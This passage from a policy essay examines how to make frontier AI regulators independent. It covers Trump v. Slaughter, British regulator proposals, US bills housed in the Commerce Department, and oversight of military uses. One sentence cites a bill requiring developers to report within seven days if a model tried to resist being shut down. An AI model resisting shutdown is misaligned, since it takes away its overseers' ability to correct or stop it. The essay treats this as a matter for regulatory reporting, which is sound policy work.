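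The state's Department of Technology advises every year on which models and developers SB 53 should cover. It belongs to the same Government Operations Agency, as does the department that handles much of the state's purchasing. This overlap is awkward because an agency that wanted to attract start-ups to CalCompute could benefit from a narrow definition of a frontier developer. The danger is small, since the Department of Technology only makes recommendations and the legislature would have to change the law.

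### What *Trump v. Slaughter* leaves

Congress used to protect regulators by letting a president dismiss commissioners only for a good reason, such as neglect of duty. On 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that this protection was unconstitutional for the Federal Trade Commission. It overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had allowed such protections. The majority reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, who must therefore be able to remove anyone who exercises it.

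The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the president can probably now fire members of dozens of similar commissions without cause. The same would almost certainly apply to members of an AI commission that issued binding rules, fined companies or sued them. The Court upheld removal protection for Federal Reserve governors the same day because of the central bank's "distinct historical tradition", which a new AI regulator wouldn't have. It didn't settle whether a president can directly remove lower officials whom an agency head appointed.

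Congress can still require Senate approval of appointments, a quorum for decisions or a supermajority vote. How well these rules protect safety depends on what happens when the commission doesn't act. Suppose a five-member AI commission needs three members to act, and a president who dislikes it dismisses three and nominates no replacements. If developers need the commission's approval to release a model, no one can get it, and companies will soon complain to the president. If developers can release a model unless the commission objects, the commission can no longer stop them, and they have no reason to press the president to fill the seats.

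Voting rules have the same effect. If approving a release took four votes, the minority party's two members could block a dangerous model, but if stopping a release took four votes, any two members could protect a developer by voting against a halt. The law would also have to specify four votes, not four-fifths of the sitting members, because a president could otherwise dismiss the two dissenters and leave their seats empty.

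A body that only tests models could have more independence. According to the publisher's summary of the US Supreme Court's *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), Congress may create independent agencies to help with its own functions. Congress could therefore set up a testing office outside the president's control, like its own auditors, and have it publish its findings. The office couldn't fine a developer or block a release, because enforcing the law against private parties is an executive power. It would probably need a congressional subpoena or the company's consent to access a model.

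The ruling concerns the federal government, so California can still keep its enforcer independent of its governor. It therefore matters more whether federal AI laws allow state ones.

### The British proposals

Britain has no equivalent constitutional obstacle, but ministers have been reluctant to create a regulator. When asked about giving the AI Security Institute statutory powers, Clark said that existing regulators should oversee most AI where people use it (*AI Security Institute*, 2025). Lloyd gave much the same answer to a question about binding functions (*AI Security Institute*, 2025). In April 2026, Narayan said the Institute's role was to gather evidence to inform government decisions, according to Parallel Parliament.

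MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026) reports that the Ada Lovelace Institute called in July for a dedicated regulator that could compel access to models, set conditions for their release and intervene when it identified harm. The research group praised the AI Security Institute's technical work but thought it too disconnected from regulatory action. The proposal deals well with access and power, but it would address the government's own conflicts of interest only if the regulator sat outside the departments that promote and buy AI, and if its powers also covered publicly owned machines.

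The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), published in September, also calls for a single regulator. The committee's chair, Alex Sobel, wants the new body to set policy, monitor performance and enforce the rules. The committee's full report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), covers harms as varied as sexualised deepfakes, the profiling of prisoners and automated discipline at work. These problems affect far more people today than dangerous frontier models do, but a regulator responsible for all of them might easily neglect the risk of a rare catastrophe, so it would need a separate frontier division with its own budget.

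In November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed ten gaps in British AI safety. Among them were that there is no legal power to get access to models, no controls on training and internal use, and no power to halt deployment. The committee pointed out that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee action when the Institute's assessment differs from a company's.

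The business committee also wrote that decisions about acceptable risk must ultimately rest with government, accountable to Parliament. Ministers could keep that responsibility and still have an independent regulator if they set the limits in advance and left the regulator to apply them. When ministers decide how much help with making a pathogen is too much, they wouldn't yet know which company will exceed the limit, or whether the state will own shares in it.

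Campaigners disagree about whether to build on the Institute or create a new regulator. Figueiredo (2026) reports in *UK needs regulation to tackle superintelligent AI, researchers, lawmakers say* that speakers at an event in Parliament wanted licences for advanced AI and a legal footing for the Institute. Giving the Institute regulatory powers would be quicker, but companies that cooperate now because it can't punish them might cooperate less.

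The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* accepts that a frontier regulator may eventually be needed, but notes a debate about whether to wait until the science of AI safety is more mature. Rough's House of Commons briefing, *AI safety* (2026), likewise describes continuing disagreement about what the risks are and how best to reduce them. This is a good reason not to write detailed technical standards into law, but a poor reason to delay compulsory access, which would help the government resolve the disagreement.

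### Three American bills, one department

By December 2026, members of Congress had written three major proposals for regulating frontier AI. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, compared them in *The strongest AI bills yet*. All three would put the regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None has become law.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Companies would therefore suffer if the regulator stopped working, so a president would have some reason to keep it running. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, so officials would have more room to favour a company their department wanted to help.

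The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for some of the harm their models cause. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start. The evaluators would see training runs that a test before release would miss. But they might come to sympathise with the people they worked beside, as some oil inspectors did in Louisiana. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which stations inspectors at reactors, reduces this risk by limiting how long each inspector can stay at one site.

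The Commerce Department already tests frontier models, controls exports and, under a presidential order of July 2025, is responsible for promoting exports of American AI systems. It also had a leading part in the government's purchase of Intel shares. If it also housed the regulator, the same secretary could have to decide whether a model was safe enough to release and whether to help its developer sell it abroad. One advantage of choosing Commerce is that the regulator would be separate from the Energy Department, which owns the largest public AI machines.

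Other proposals would give Commerce similar work. Simmons & Simmons' *AI View* (2026) describes a bill that would give the department 180 days to decide which capabilities were dangerous enough to cover. Developers would have to report within seven days if, for example, a model tried to resist being shut down.

ControlAI, a campaign group, instead proposes a safety regulator outside the Commerce Department. The regulator's leaders would not report to the official responsible for AI exports. That would be a substantial improvement, even though the president could still dismiss them after *Slaughter*.

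If the regulator stays in Commerce, the Atlantic Council recommends that the department's testers carry out safety reviews and that its export-control bureau impose restrictions only on the basis of the testers' written findings. Congressional committees would receive the evidence within 48 hours, and emergency orders would expire after 30 days unless officials renewed them with new evidence. These rules would check an overzealous department, but checking a lenient one would also require sending Congress any finding of serious danger that the bureau decided not to act on.

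Staffing matters as much as legal power. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) examined a proposed framework that would require federal testing before release but let developers release their models if the testers missed their deadline. If the testers could examine ten models a year and developers submitted fifteen, five could be released untested. A department that wanted a lenient regulator could therefore get one by leaving posts unfilled.

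### Defence and intelligence

Exemptions for defence and intelligence are the hardest gap to close, because these agencies are often the government's most eager buyers of AI and can keep their reasons secret. The Convention on Nuclear Safety covers only civil power stations. The EU's AI Act excludes systems that governments use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. California's SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's federal contract, so a federal agency could override part of the state's safety law by adding a conflicting term to a contract.

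A complete exemption for the armed forces would be unwise, even if one thinks they should have great freedom. An agency that tests a model may also want to use it, as the National Security Agency did in 2026, and may advise on whether everyone else can have it. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes decisions about access to frontier models moving out of open politics.

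Inspectors with security clearance could check secret uses without publishing them. They could find out whether an agency had properly isolated a dangerous model, and whether the people judging its safety also had a programme that depended on the model. Britain's civil nuclear regulator licenses the country's nuclear warhead factories, checking the safety of the sites but not the design of the warheads. An AI inspector could similarly check containment and testing without reviewing military targets. RUSI's *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* argues that outsiders can examine sensitive models if rules and secure systems protect the models from theft and tampering.

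Inspectors are not independent of an agency that can withdraw their security clearance. Another part of government should therefore grant it, and inspectors who lose it should be able to appeal. The British Institute would also need some independence from its military partners. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* (2025) notes that the British Institute works with the defence ministry's science laboratory. This probably gives its staff knowledge they couldn't get elsewhere, but the ministry might also buy the models they test.

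An inspector general, an internal watchdog found in most American departments, has staff with security clearance and can examine how both officials and an AI model behaved. But the defence secretary can stop the Pentagon's inspector general from investigating some secret matters, though he must explain the decision to Congress. President Trump also dismissed about 17 inspectors general in January 2025, including the Pentagon's.

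A legislative committee is harder for a president or minister to dismiss. Congress's intelligence committees can hold secret hearings and cut a programme's funding. Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee can also examine secret work, although the prime minister can remove sensitive material from its reports. Both kinds of committee would need technical staff to judge a frontier model, and their members may be as eager as the agency to stay ahead of China.

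Another country's testing institute would have the skills and no stake in the agency's budget. But it might want the model for its own country's spies, or fear losing access after a harsh report. The Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access* (2026) quotes a Commons committee's warning that Britain "may not be able to count even on its allies" for access. Few governments would show a foreign institute their most secret uses of AI. Allies could more realistically check each other's testing methods, using models that both already had.

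The most workable combination is probably inspectors with security clearances who report to a legislative committee. The inspectors could also publish how many systems they examined and how many failed, which would reveal little to an enemy.

### The case against separation

Separating the regulator from the government's own AI laboratories could leave both short of skilled staff. The people best qualified to regulate frontier AI are often helping to build or buy it. Few specialists have run very large training jobs, and a separate regulator would have to compete for them with those laboratories as well as with private companies. The business committee thought the British Institute's work depended on access to talent, and it wanted the government to protect that access.

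Temporary transfers would recover some of this expertise. An engineer from a national supercomputer could spend two years at the regulator, as long as they didn't judge their former employer's runs and their next promotion didn't depend on its managers. This would cost money, and some people would refuse the restrictions. If a small country would lose too many people this way, it may do better to share a regulator with its neighbours.

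Separation may also slow decisions. Mark and Scher worry that American administrative procedure is already too slow for AI, and negotiations between two agencies would add to the delay. But speed depends more on an agency's powers than on its place in government. An independent director could halt a model within an hour and give written reasons the next day. A five-member commission would take longer, though it would be harder for one politician or company to control.

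The more difficult objection is that AI companies could capture an independent regulator. A regulator cut off from ministries and public laboratories may learn about AI mainly from the companies it regulates. Its staff may hope to work for those companies later, and it will have few allies in cabinet when the companies lobby against it. A minister with other responsibilities might be better able to resist one company's demands, if only because a rival company has demands too. Separating the regulator from the rest of government could then replace a bias towards the government's projects with a bias towards the largest private developers.

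A government can limit that danger by giving the regulator its own computers and laboratory, and a legal right to records from publicly owned computers. It could also require departing senior staff to wait before joining developers. These measures make a separate regulator more expensive, and the waiting period would deter some of the specialists it most needs. But keeping the regulator inside a ministry that promotes AI wouldn't prevent industry from capturing it, because companies lobby those ministries too, and their officials have more reasons to agree to what companies want.
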